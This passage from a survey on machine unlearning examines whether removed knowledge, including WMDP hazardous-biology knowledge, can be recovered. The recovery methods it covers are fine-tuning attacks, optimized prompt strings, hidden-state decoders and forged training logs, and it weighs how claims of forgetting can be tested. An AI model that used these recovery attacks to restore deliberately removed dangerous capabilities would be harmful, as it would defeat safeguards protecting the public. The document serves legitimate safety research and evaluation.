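4. Every capable model therefore fails, and the standard cannot tell a good unlearning method from no unlearning at all.

The argument that no model can meet a worst-case standard holds if the attacker has no limits. Its practical importance depends on how much freedom an attacker needs to make a model that never saw the data fail. If a single prompt or an afternoon of training is enough, the argument also rules out worst-case standards with realistic attack budgets. If the attacker needs far more than that, it rules out only standards with unrealistically large attack budgets, which nobody needs to use.

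### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

The argument in *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new concept or task from a description in the prompt. In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model must still understand "big", "striped" and "cat" to discuss zebras and pets. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

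Retraining a model without any text about tigers does not help, because it still learns what "big" and "striped" mean from other text. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to keep a model from helping with a dangerous task must also filter its inputs and outputs, and they expect such filters to be imperfect too.

This argument is strong for knowledge that follows from other knowledge and weak for arbitrary facts about a person. A user who defines a tiger in one sentence may receive many correct conclusions that the sentence did not contain. But no other knowledge implies the digits of a forgotten telephone number, so the user would have to type the number to get it back. Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their claim. They establish that removed knowledge can return through the prompt, but because they report no experiments, they do not establish how well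 this works for a difficult subject.

### What filtered models resisted

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without most of the text on the hazardous biology that WMDP tests, then attacked those models. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of two filters removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9 per cent in the final one. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

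O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on scientific papers about the removed topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the safeguards they compared, trains a model to scramble its internal states on harmful topics. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid this safeguard but did not teach the filtered models any of the missing biology.

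These results contradict the last step of the argument when the attack has a limited training budget. The same amount of retraining recovered much more from some models than from others, so a worst-case standard with a stated training budget distinguishes them.

Each attack had a modest budget of about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good training text may be harder to obtain than computing power, because the WMDP team reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. They also accept that a stronger attack might recover more.

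The filter gave no protection when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions and supplied each one with a scientific paper's summary that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using the supplied text, but no model withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text.

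This confirms that a model can return knowledge it never learned, but here the attacker already had the page containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could read the page without a model. The result would be more worrying if the models had combined supplied facts into something the pages did not state, as in the tiger example, but these questions did not test that.

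### The capacity of a prompt and its contents

An attacker can also supply information without knowing it, through an automated search for an effective prompt. Feng and colleagues examined another team's attack, which used a string of 100 tokens to raise an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55 per cent. The model's vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens, so the string could carry

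$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500\text{ bits}.$$

There were just under 1,300 questions with four options each, and naming one option out of four takes 2 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate the information in the recovered answers as

$$1{,}300\times 2\times 0.55\approx 1{,}430\text{ bits}.$$

The string could therefore have contained the answers, and they conclude that the attack cannot show whether the model still held them.

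The second figure is too high, because a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time without any help. If the answers are otherwise unpredictable, the least information that can raise accuracy to a share $p$ is

$$2-h(p)-(1-p)\log_2 3\ \text{ bits per question},\qquad h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For 55 per cent, this is about 0.29 bits per question, or 380 bits in total. The string could hold almost four times as much, so the correction strengthens the claim about capacity.

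But the string did not necessarily contain as much information about the answers as it had room for. The attackers fitted it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and the search never received the other answers. The search did have one indirect source of information about them, because it favoured strings that brought the unlearned model's internal states close to those of the original model, which still held the knowledge. It compared those states only on the few questions used for fitting, so it is hard to see how hundreds of bits about other questions could have reached the string.

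Feng and colleagues support their conclusion with their Llama experiment, in which a fitted string raised accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, or roughly 180 more questions answered correctly. The string could have encoded answers from the memorising copy they used to find it, but they report no control for this, such as a string fitted on a copy that had memorised wrong answers.

The string may instead have given the model a test-taking strategy. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, and a prompt can convey that rule in very few bits. The answer format also made a large difference. In a test by Feng and colleagues, an unlearned model with a fitted string scored 53.9 per cent when they graded its most probable letter, but 26.3 per cent when they graded the answer it wrote out.

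The bit count is more useful for showing when a prompt could not have supplied all the answers. On questions without such patterns, a string would need about 25 tokens to carry 380 bits. If a ten-token string raised a model's accuracy from chance to 55 per cent, the model must have contributed some knowledge. An evaluator can therefore rule out the objection that the prompt supplied the answers by limiting the prompt's length in advance.

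### When only the model and the forget set remain

Some limits on unlearning hold even when no attacker brings in information. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) study methods that receive only the original model and the forget set, such as gradient ascent on the forget set.

Suppose a program learns the pass mark of an exam from examples and stores only the lowest passing mark it has seen. One training set contains passes at 50, 52 and 70, and another contains passes at 50, 65 and 70, so the program stores 50 in both cases. Someone then asks to delete the example at 50. Retraining without it would give 52 for the first set and 65 for the second, but a method given only the stored mark and the deletion request cannot determine which is right.

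The theorem turns this into a limit on certified removal. It requires the guarantee to hold for every dataset and every permitted request. It also requires that a request to forget nothing leave the model nearly unchanged, except with a small probability $u$. Without this second requirement, a method that always returned the same useless model would pass.

Suppose that $N$ datasets lead to the same original model, but that retraining after the same deletion leads to $N$ clearly different models. In the strictest version of certified removal, where $\delta$ is 0, the theorem gives

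$$\epsilon\ \ge\ \max\left\{\ln N+\ln(1-u),\ \ \ln\frac{N-1}{N}-\ln u\right\}.$$

To prove this, we draw a region around each of the $N$ retrained models so that no two regions overlap. Retraining followed by an empty request ends in the correct region with probability at least $1-u$. The unlearning method receives identical inputs in all $N$ cases, so its output distribution is the same in each. To stay close to all the retrained models, this distribution must assign probability at least $e^{-\epsilon}(1-u)$ to every region. The $N$ probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, which gives the first bound. The same reasoning about outputs outside the correct region gives the second.

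With just two datasets and $u$ equal to 1 per cent, $\epsilon$ must be at least 3.9. With a guarantee that weak, an attacker could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one up to 98 per cent of the time. Radić and colleagues show that no finite $\epsilon$ works for all datasets when the model is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin.

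A model can avoid this problem by storing more about its training data. Radić and colleagues derive a minimum for this storage by adding up the new information that each possible retrained model would reveal, then subtracting an allowance for error. In their construction, a threshold program like the one for exam marks has 1,000 examples from about a million possible points. Its ordinary output carries about 10 bits of information about those examples, but it must keep about 1,000 bits to support exact deletion of up to 100 of them. This extra memorisation of people's data is awkward for privacy.

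The theorem limits data-level unlearning only for developers who no longer have the retain set or any saved record of training. A developer who has the retain set can retrain and meet the standard. Like Brimhall and colleagues' proof about noisy answers, the theorem concerns closeness to retraining and sets no minimum on what an attacker could extract. It also covers the hardest datasets for simple learners, and Radić and colleagues leave open whether it applies to large modern models.

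### Concepts that overlap inside the model

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) consider knowledge-level unlearning in models that generate images from text. They want a model that never draws a horse, whatever the prompt, but still draws donkeys. This resembles the tiger problem, except that they try to measure how much two concepts share.

While producing an image, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Prompts that lead to pictures of horses produce activations in one region of the space of possible values, and prompts for donkeys in another. The entanglement coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the horse region that other concepts also occupy. It is 0 if there is no overlap and 1 if other concepts cover the whole region.

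The theorem uses two measures of success. The first, $\epsilon$, is the highest probability of a horse in the picture for any prompt. The second, $\gamma$, limits how far unlearning moves the activations for other concepts, on average. There are two main assumptions. Moving the activations by some distance changes the probability of a horse by at most $L$ times that distance, and successful unlearning moves all activations in the horse region by at least some minimum. Wang and colleagues then derive

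$$\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\epsilon)}{L}.$$

The proof considers a prompt that produced a horse with near certainty before unlearning. After unlearning, it must do so with probability at most $\epsilon$, so its activations must move by at least $(1-\epsilon)/L$. Because other concepts share part of the region, their activations move too, so no method can have both $\epsilon=0$ and $\gamma=0$ when $\kappa$ is above zero.

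The step from horses to other concepts needs a strong further assumption. Ponies might occupy half of the horse region while prompts about ponies make up a tiny part of all prompts about other things. Then $\kappa$ is at least 0.5, but the average over other prompts hardly changes. The theorem also does not cover a filter that inspects each finished picture and blocks horses, since it moves no activations. $\gamma$ measures movement inside the model, which need not spoil a picture.

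Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods of removing five concepts from Stable Diffusion: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. The table gives average percentages for four of the methods. Indirect prompts describe a typical setting for the concept, such as a jockey at a racetrack for horses, without naming the concept itself.

| Method | Concept absent when the prompt names it | Concept present after an indirect prompt | Related concepts preserved |
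|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method scored both above 90 in the first column and above 80 in the last. STEREO also did more damage when the estimated overlap was higher. It preserved 32 per cent of related concepts for castles (estimated $\kappa$ of 0.27) but only 2 per cent for dogs (0.89). Five more concepts, tested with four methods, showed a weaker trend in the same direction.

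Wang and colleagues use the rate for indirect prompts as a stand-in for $\epsilon$, but that rate is an average over a set of prompts, while $\epsilon$ is a maximum over all prompts. The experiments therefore show a trade-off between average erasure and average preservation. Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem limits only the combination of worst-case forgetting with full preservation of related concepts. A model that draws only noise never draws a horse, so worst-case forgetting alone is still possible.

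### Recovery at the retrained model's price

The main reply to the charge of unattainability is to compare the unlearned model with a retrained one under the same attack. Let $C_M(t)$ be the lowest cost at which a permitted attacker can bring the model $M$ to a level $t$ of the forgotten knowledge. The cost might be the number of prompts, training steps or tokens. The relative standard requires

$$C_{\text{unlearned}}(t)\ \ge\ C_{\text{retrained}}(t)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

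A model retrained without the data meets this standard by definition, so the standard is attainable. An attacker can supply the knowledge to either the retrained or the unlearned model. The unlearned model fails only if recovering the knowledge from it takes less effort than from the retrained model.

Evaluators need to compare an unlearned model with one that never saw the data, even when the attacker supplies nothing from the forget set. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each fictional author in TOFU and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some of them. Its accuracy improved on the remaining questions, although it had not been trained on any information about these authors before. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that old knowledge had returned.

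*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows how demanding the relative standard can be. In one experiment, a language model with 100 million weights was trained on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then had to forget Korean. The retrained model had the same design but was trained only on the English text. In a second experiment, models had to forget multiplication and division but still add and subtract.

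They first tested an ideal case, training the original model to imitate the retrained model's output probabilities on both English and Korean until the two nearly agreed. Then they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps. The imitating model relearned Korean much faster than the retrained one, and the arithmetic experiment gave the same result. Two models can therefore behave almost identically in ordinary tests and still differ greatly in how much training an attacker needs to restore the missing knowledge.

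Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the same retrained model, a process called distillation. The new model relearned about as slowly as the retrained model. They concluded that the old weights had kept some of the ability, even though it no longer affected the outputs.

They then replaced the retrained model with one a developer could actually have. They applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model and distilled the result into a new model with random weights. They attacked each model at several learning rates and, for each number of steps, kept the result from the rate that recovered the most. The distilled models always relearned more slowly than the models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases their relearning curves came close to that of the retrained model. The gain was smaller when the unlearning method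 had worked badly. In arithmetic, for example, RMU left only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction, against 80 per cent for the best method.

Distillation into random weights means training a whole new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partially. Their method, UNDO, shrinks the weights $\theta$ of the unlearned model and adds random noise $N$,

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N,$$

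then repairs the damage by distillation from the unlearned model. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old weights and makes the repair more expensive. They scored the result by how far it closes the gap to retraining:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{retrained}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where $P$ is performance on the forgotten task after the attack. A score of 0 means no improvement over ordinary unlearning, and 1 means that the model resists as well as a retrained one.

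At its strongest setting, UNDO matched retraining while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas retraining requires someone to find all the unwanted text first. The saving in computation would not help much with a steady stream of removal requests, but it could be worthwhile for removing a single dangerous subject, especially if the developer already planned to distill the model to make it cheaper to run.

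The evidence for larger models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, with WMDP as the forget set. It slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by almost 5 per cent, and other methods achieved similar trade-offs. They suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training. They did not compare UNDO with a retrained Gemma, so the experiment does not show whether the model met the relative standard. The same problem arises for any large model, because the test requires retraining, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

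### When the retrained model is a poor yardstick

A model can also resist an attacker better than one that never saw the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to a billion weights on web text after removing the fifth that was most medical. After every 50 training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to make each model predict such papers as well as a model trained on everything. At the largest size, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone and 2.09 million against the combined method, about 20 times as many. General performance was nearly the same, although the combined method harmed knowledge of biology somewhat more.

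For hazardous knowledge, stronger resistance to relearning than that of a model retrained without the data is a better result, and a developer who aimed only to match retraining would not seek it. For a privacy request, such unusual resistance could reveal that someone had suppressed the material.

The figures also show that a ratio of the tokens needed for recovery can hide how small both numbers are. An attacker could collect two million tokens of medical text with little effort. The filtered model's 0.10 million tokens is also far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used, even though both studies tested filtering. The models and subjects differed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the studies defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which it can learn partly from style and vocabulary, while O'Brien and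 colleagues tested models with specific questions. A relative standard therefore has to specify the level of recovery as well as the attack.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether slow recovery indicates missing knowledge. Their example is a model with a single weight $a$. The input $X$ is either $-1$ or $+1$, the correct answer is $X$, and the model outputs $aX$. With $a=0$, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. The squared-error loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, so one training step of size 1 moves $a$ from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right.

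The reverse can also happen, because a model's weights can be rewritten in many forms that give identical answers to every prompt but respond differently to further training. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the published models of O'Brien and colleagues in this way, and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse. They call the reported resistance an artefact of how the weights represent the model, but later limit the conclusion to their own runs, which lasted about 300 steps instead of 10,000. Even so, a developer could make an unlearned model look as resistant as a retrained one without removing anything. A fair test of the relative standard must let the attacker rewrite the weights first, and must use the successful attack that needs the fewest resources on each model, even if the two attacks differ.

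## Information left in the weights: can a claim of forgetting be confirmed or refuted?

How quickly a model relearns a fact is an unreliable guide to whether the fact is still in its weights, as the single-weight example showed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what the weights contain, without mentioning an attacker. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training texts had said so, the weights after successful unlearning should not be predictably different. They may differ because of chance in training, but not because of the year.

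### Zero information about the answer

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and let $W$ be the unlearned weights. Their mutual information is

$$I(W;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid W).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone examines the weights, which is 1 bit here. $H(Y\mid W)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is 1 bit if the weights fully determine the answer, about 0.53 bits if they always leave a reader 90 per cent sure, and 0 if the reader can still only guess at random. Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the mutual information is 0.

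The formula covers every attacker because no calculation on the weights can add information about $Y$. When the mutual information is 0, nobody can guess $Y$ better than a coin toss, however much computing power they have. This is stricter than a worst-case standard for realistic attackers. Suppose an unlearning method encrypted the answer with a public key, stored the key and the encrypted answer in the weights, and destroyed the private key. The weights would still determine the answer, so they would contain the full bit, although no realistic attacker could read it.

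The definition is more lenient than the cryptographic game in one respect. A model with a harmless quirk, such as answering "purple" to a string of nonsense, loses the game but can still meet the definition, because the quirk reveals nothing about the founding year.

Deeb and Roger apply the definition only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. Without this restriction, even a model retrained without the facts could fail to meet the definition. For example, it would still be able to guess from the name that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

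Nobody can calculate this mutual information from a single finished model, because it depends on all the models that either answer might have produced. To measure it directly, a developer would have to train many models, half on texts that give the World Health Organization's founding year as 1948 and half on texts that give it as 1949, unlearn the year in each, and show that nothing in the weights separates the two groups. With billions of weights per model, showing this would again require a search for the best way to tell the groups apart, which is a search for the strongest attacker.

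### Training on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger therefore test for information indirectly. They unlearn a set of facts that are independent of one another, then randomly divide the set into a large part $T$ and a small part $V$. The attacker receives the unlearned model and the facts in $T$, trains the model on them, and tests it on $V$. Since the facts in $T$ reveal nothing about those in $V$, the training should not teach the model any answers in $V$. It may, however, undo a general habit of hiding them. The developer's aim is to find the unlearning method $U$ that solves

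$$\min_U\ \max_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{T,V}\big[\text{accuracy on }V\text{ after the attack}\big].$$

This reintroduces the attacker that the definition left out, along with the usual combination of a maximum over attacks and an average over facts.

The main experiments used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights and multiple-choice questions with four options. In each run, the attacker trained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. Three of the four datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 785 questions from WMDP left after Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates. For MMLU, they grouped the subjects so that $T$ and $V$ came from different fields. The fourth paired random names with random birth years, and they first taught the model these pairs by fine-tuning.

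The tests covered gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, with settings that reduced accuracy on other material by at most 5 per cent. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after the attack, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For pretrained knowledge, it was at least 88 per cent with every method. For the random birthdays, it was also high with RMU but below 35 per cent with the other two methods.

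The recovery rate is not adjusted for guessing, which gives 25 per cent accuracy. If the original model scores 80 per cent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of about 70 per cent. That is 83 per cent of the way from guessing to the original's score, so most of the knowledge has still come back. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 25 to 31 per cent if the original scored between 80 and 100 per cent, so rates just below 35 per cent are little better than guessing.

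Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, the attack still recovered much of the knowledge about years. An earlier experiment, which Feng and colleagues cite, needed far less training to restore accuracy. RMU had lowered a model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent, and training on five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4 per cent. Five samples could hardly teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, and always choosing the longest option would not explain the result, because it would score only 46 per cent.

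The birthdays also allowed a control that was impossible for pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger ran the attack on a model that had never seen the birthdays, and their highest accuracy was 31.2 per cent. This may be above the 25 per cent expected from guessing only because they took the best of many scores. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names had accidentally appeared more than once with different birthdays, and the attack had recovered the information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the attack could no longer recover most of the information when the unlearning method was gradient difference or random incorrect answers.

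As a second control, Deeb and Roger checked whether the test can detect knowledge that is certainly there. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by changing only the second half, so the first half still contained the information. The attack raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays from 35 to 83 per cent. With four equally likely answers, 83 per cent accuracy requires at least 1.1 of the 2 bits needed to identify each correct answer.

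A high score on $V$ is thus good evidence that information remained, provided the facts are independent, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their attack might fail against a method that hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because uncovering one fact would not reveal the others.

### Information in hidden states and in outputs

An attacker can also look for the answer inside the model while it processes a question. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how an answer can remain there without reaching the output. At its last step, a language model turns its hidden state, a long list of numbers, into a score for each token, and then turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If moving the hidden state in a certain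 direction only shifts all the scores equally, the model can store information along that direction without affecting what it writes.

Their theorem puts a lower bound on the information in the hidden state $R$ and an upper bound on the information in the next token $Z$:

$$I(S;R)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

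$S$ is the meaning of the right answer and $C$ is the text so far. $\mu_S$ is the average position along the chosen direction for answers with meaning $S$, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise around that average, and $\varepsilon$ measures how unevenly the direction shifts the scores. The entropy power $N$ measures spread and equals the variance for a normal distribution. If $\mu_S$ is normally distributed with variance 15, the noise has variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, then the hidden state contains at least 2 bits about the answer and the next token contains at most about 0.002 bits.

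The theorem shows that the two quantities can differ, but not that any unlearning method makes them differ. Its first bound also departs from the definition that Deeb and Roger use, because $S$ varies across questions rather than across possible answers to one question. Hidden states differ between questions even in a model that was never trained on the facts, and these differences alone give some information about which answer goes with which state. The entropy power of a quantity with finitely many values is 0, so the first bound also gives no guarantee for a yes-or-no fact.

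Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer to produce the forgotten answers from the hidden states. They used 80 per cent of the forget-set questions for training and the rest for testing. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders generally recovered more than the models' outputs revealed. When asked when the presenter Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model unlearned by negative preference optimization answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

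Reisizadeh and colleagues did not train such decoders on a retrained model, so it is unclear how much of the recovered material came from the unlearned models. On TOFU, some of it could have come from patterns that the fictional authors share. The stag party example is suggestive, but a decoder that guesses nearby years will sometimes be right.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also trained models to resist the decoders, using a method called PARS. They claim perfect forgetting on TOFU in their introduction, but their results table does not support this. PARS reduced the share of leaking answers from 26.7 to 13.0 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent for the best earlier method. With 64 answers per question, it still leaked on 73.7 per cent of questions. PARS did better on news articles, where it reproduced less of the text after relearning than any other method they tested. On a membership test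 for TOFU, the PARS model scored −104.6, while all the others scored between −1.8 and −6.3. They treat a lower score as better, but such an extreme score would make it easy to identify the model as unlearned.

### What successful and failed attacks can settle

Each of these tests can find leftover information but cannot show that none is left. Critics of worst-case standards conclude that no evidence can settle whether a model has forgotten something. The claim that no attacker can extract a fact covers all possible attackers, so one successful attack refutes it, but no number of failed attacks confirms it. A successful attack can also confirm the claim that the fact is still in the model, but a defender of that claim can dismiss any failed attack as too weak.

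| Claim | After one successful attack | After many failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker can extract the fact | Refuted | Unsettled |
| The fact is still in the weights | Confirmed, if the attack neither guessed nor supplied it | Unsettled |
| No attacker of a stated kind can extract the fact | Refuted, if the attacker was of that kind | Unsettled, unless the attacks cover every possibility |
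| Only retraining can prevent extraction | Unsettled | Unsettled |

A developer's claim that a model has forgotten something is therefore falsifiable, because anyone with a working attack can refute it. The charge of unfalsifiability applies instead to a critic who insists that the knowledge must still be there but won't name an attack that would find it.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, made a related argument that observation cannot refute a claim that some measure is necessary for computer security. An example is "if your password has fewer than eight characters, you are not secure". Refuting this would require finding a short password that is secure, but nobody can observe that an account will never be broken into. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute the claim,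 because the account could still be broken into later. A claim that a measure is sufficient, however, can be refuted by a single break-in.

Herley's argument applies to unlearning claims such as "only retraining is safe" or "a model is safe only if its weights contain no information about the fact". If a method that used less compute than retraining resisted every attack for ten years, critics could still say that the right attack had not yet been found. Deeb and Roger do not make such claims. They recommend removing the information because it is hard to tell whether a model resists every prompt, but they accept that safety may not require removal.

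Herley also describes how precautions accumulate when people rely on such claims, because a new attack can always justify adding a precaution but no observation can justify dropping one. For example, people are commonly told to use a different random password for every account. With 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords, they would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of pi. An unlearning benchmark that adds every newly published attack and never removes any could become similarly unreasonable, especially if it includes attackers the developer will never face.

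Formal proofs have this problem too, because they start from assumptions about the attacker. Herley points out that a successful attack will expose an assumption that underestimates attackers, but nothing will expose one that overestimates them. If a developer protects a model against someone with 300 million tokens of expert text and no such person ever appears, the developer will not learn whether the protection was needed.

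### One model with two possible histories

Even someone who can read a model's weights perfectly may be unable to tell whether it has forgotten a given piece of training data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that the same weights can arise with or without that data. They compare a model to a Lego castle built from friends' bricks. If two friends own identical bricks and one asks for theirs back, the builder can hand over the other friend's spare and leave the castle untouched.

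The argument relies on how training works. At each step, the training program takes a small batch of examples, averages the changes they call for, and adjusts the weights. A different batch may call for almost the same average change. Suppose a developer keeps a log of the weights and the batch at every step, and an auditor checks it by repeating the steps. The auditor accepts a step from weights $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ with batch $B$ if

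$$\lVert w_{t+1}-g(w_t,B)\rVert\le\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the training rule and $\varepsilon$ allows for small differences between computers. A dishonest developer can replace every batch that contains the disputed example with another that passes this check. The log then says that the model never saw the example, although no weight has changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

They prove that forging becomes easier as batches grow. If $\mu$ is the average result of a step over all possible examples, $\sigma^2$ the variance for a single example and $b$ the batch size, then

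$$\Pr\big[\lVert g(w_t,B)-\mu\rVert\ge\varepsilon\big]\le\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

Making the batch 100 times larger makes this bound 100 times smaller, so two large batches probably give nearly the same result. For a small network for handwritten digits, with batches of 1,000 images, a simple random search found replacements with an error of about $10^{-6}$.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. A developer cannot prove unlearning with a final model, or even a log, and can only show an outside auditor that they ran a suitable algorithm. Mutual information supports a similar conclusion because it also depends on all the models a procedure might have produced.

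Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, reply that an informed auditor would catch the known forgeries. When they honestly repeated training steps on the same graphics processor, the results for a similar network differed by about $10^{-8}$. Forging an entire batch left errors at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest ones at two common levels of numerical precision, and 100 times as large at a third. Forging a single example in a large batch sometimes left errors much closer to the honest ones. The auditor also needs to know what hardware the developer used. In one test, honest results from two different processors differed by $10^{-6}$, so an auditor who allowed only $10^{-8}$ would have rejected an honest log.

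*The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly chosen example has almost no chance of being a successful forgery. Accidental forgeries are therefore unlikely, but a dishonest developer would search for one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) addresses that threat with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that they ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. It also includes defences against two known forging attacks.

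Forging shows more about logs than about forgetting. Suliman and colleagues found that an example is easiest to replace in a forged log when the model's loss on it is already low, because it then hardly changes the weights at that step. Even when another training history could have produced the same model, that history may be very unlikely. For example, if a random ten-digit telephone number appeared only in the forget set, retraining without that set would produce a model that recites the number about once in ten billion times. Reciting it is therefore overwhelming evidence against forgetting, regardless of what the log contains.

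Confirming that a developer followed an unlearning procedure doesn't establish that the procedure works. If an auditor confirms that the developer retrained without the forget set, we know the new model was not trained on that data, provided that no copies remained in the retain set. But if the auditor confirms only that the developer ran gradient ascent, we still don't know what information the model lost.

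Some researchers have looked for evidence that an outsider could check without retraining the model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) considers definitions based on a retrained model "generally not auditable", and proposes a statistical test of whether the outputs are independent of the removed data. But as the work on hidden states shows, independent outputs would not prove that the model itself contains no information about that data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) also distinguishes between outputs and model, and finds that no existing verification method is both accurate and widely applicable.

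*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) compares the original and unlearned models to see whether forgotten and retained examples have changed differently. None of the eleven existing methods it tested did well on both this test and the usual measures, so it adds a training step that widens the difference for auditors and a filter that hides it from users. Because a developer can create this difference on purpose, it shows that they processed the request but is weak evidence that the information is gone.

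### Claims that can fail

A developer can make a claim of forgetting easier to test by stating which attackers it covers. For example, the developer could claim that an attacker with 1,000 training steps and no text from the forget set will recover at most 30 per cent of the answers. Herley recommends the same approach for security in general, and warns that a phrase like "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague for anyone to show that the condition was met. Critics who believe that the knowledge is still there should likewise say which attack should recover it and with what resources, and then count a failure as evidence against their view.

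If the class of attackers is small enough, an evaluator can confirm the claim by trying every possible attack and finding that all of them fail. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token prompts, so an evaluator with enough computing power could try them all under greedy decoding. This is impossible with 20-token prompts, and attackers who can retrain the model have even more options. For these larger classes, testing can refute the claim but not prove it. Confidence limits from repeated sampling cover only the questions sampled. Results for one class also don't cover attackers outside it.

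Cryptographic proofs rest on assumptions that others can try to refute. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), judges these assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false. The best kind allows a short public challenge with a solution that anyone can quickly check. For example, to test the assumption that factoring is hard, one can publish the product of two large secret primes. Whoever finds the primes has refuted the assumption, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying them. Weaker kinds may need a much longer challenge, or the judge may have to run the challenger's program.

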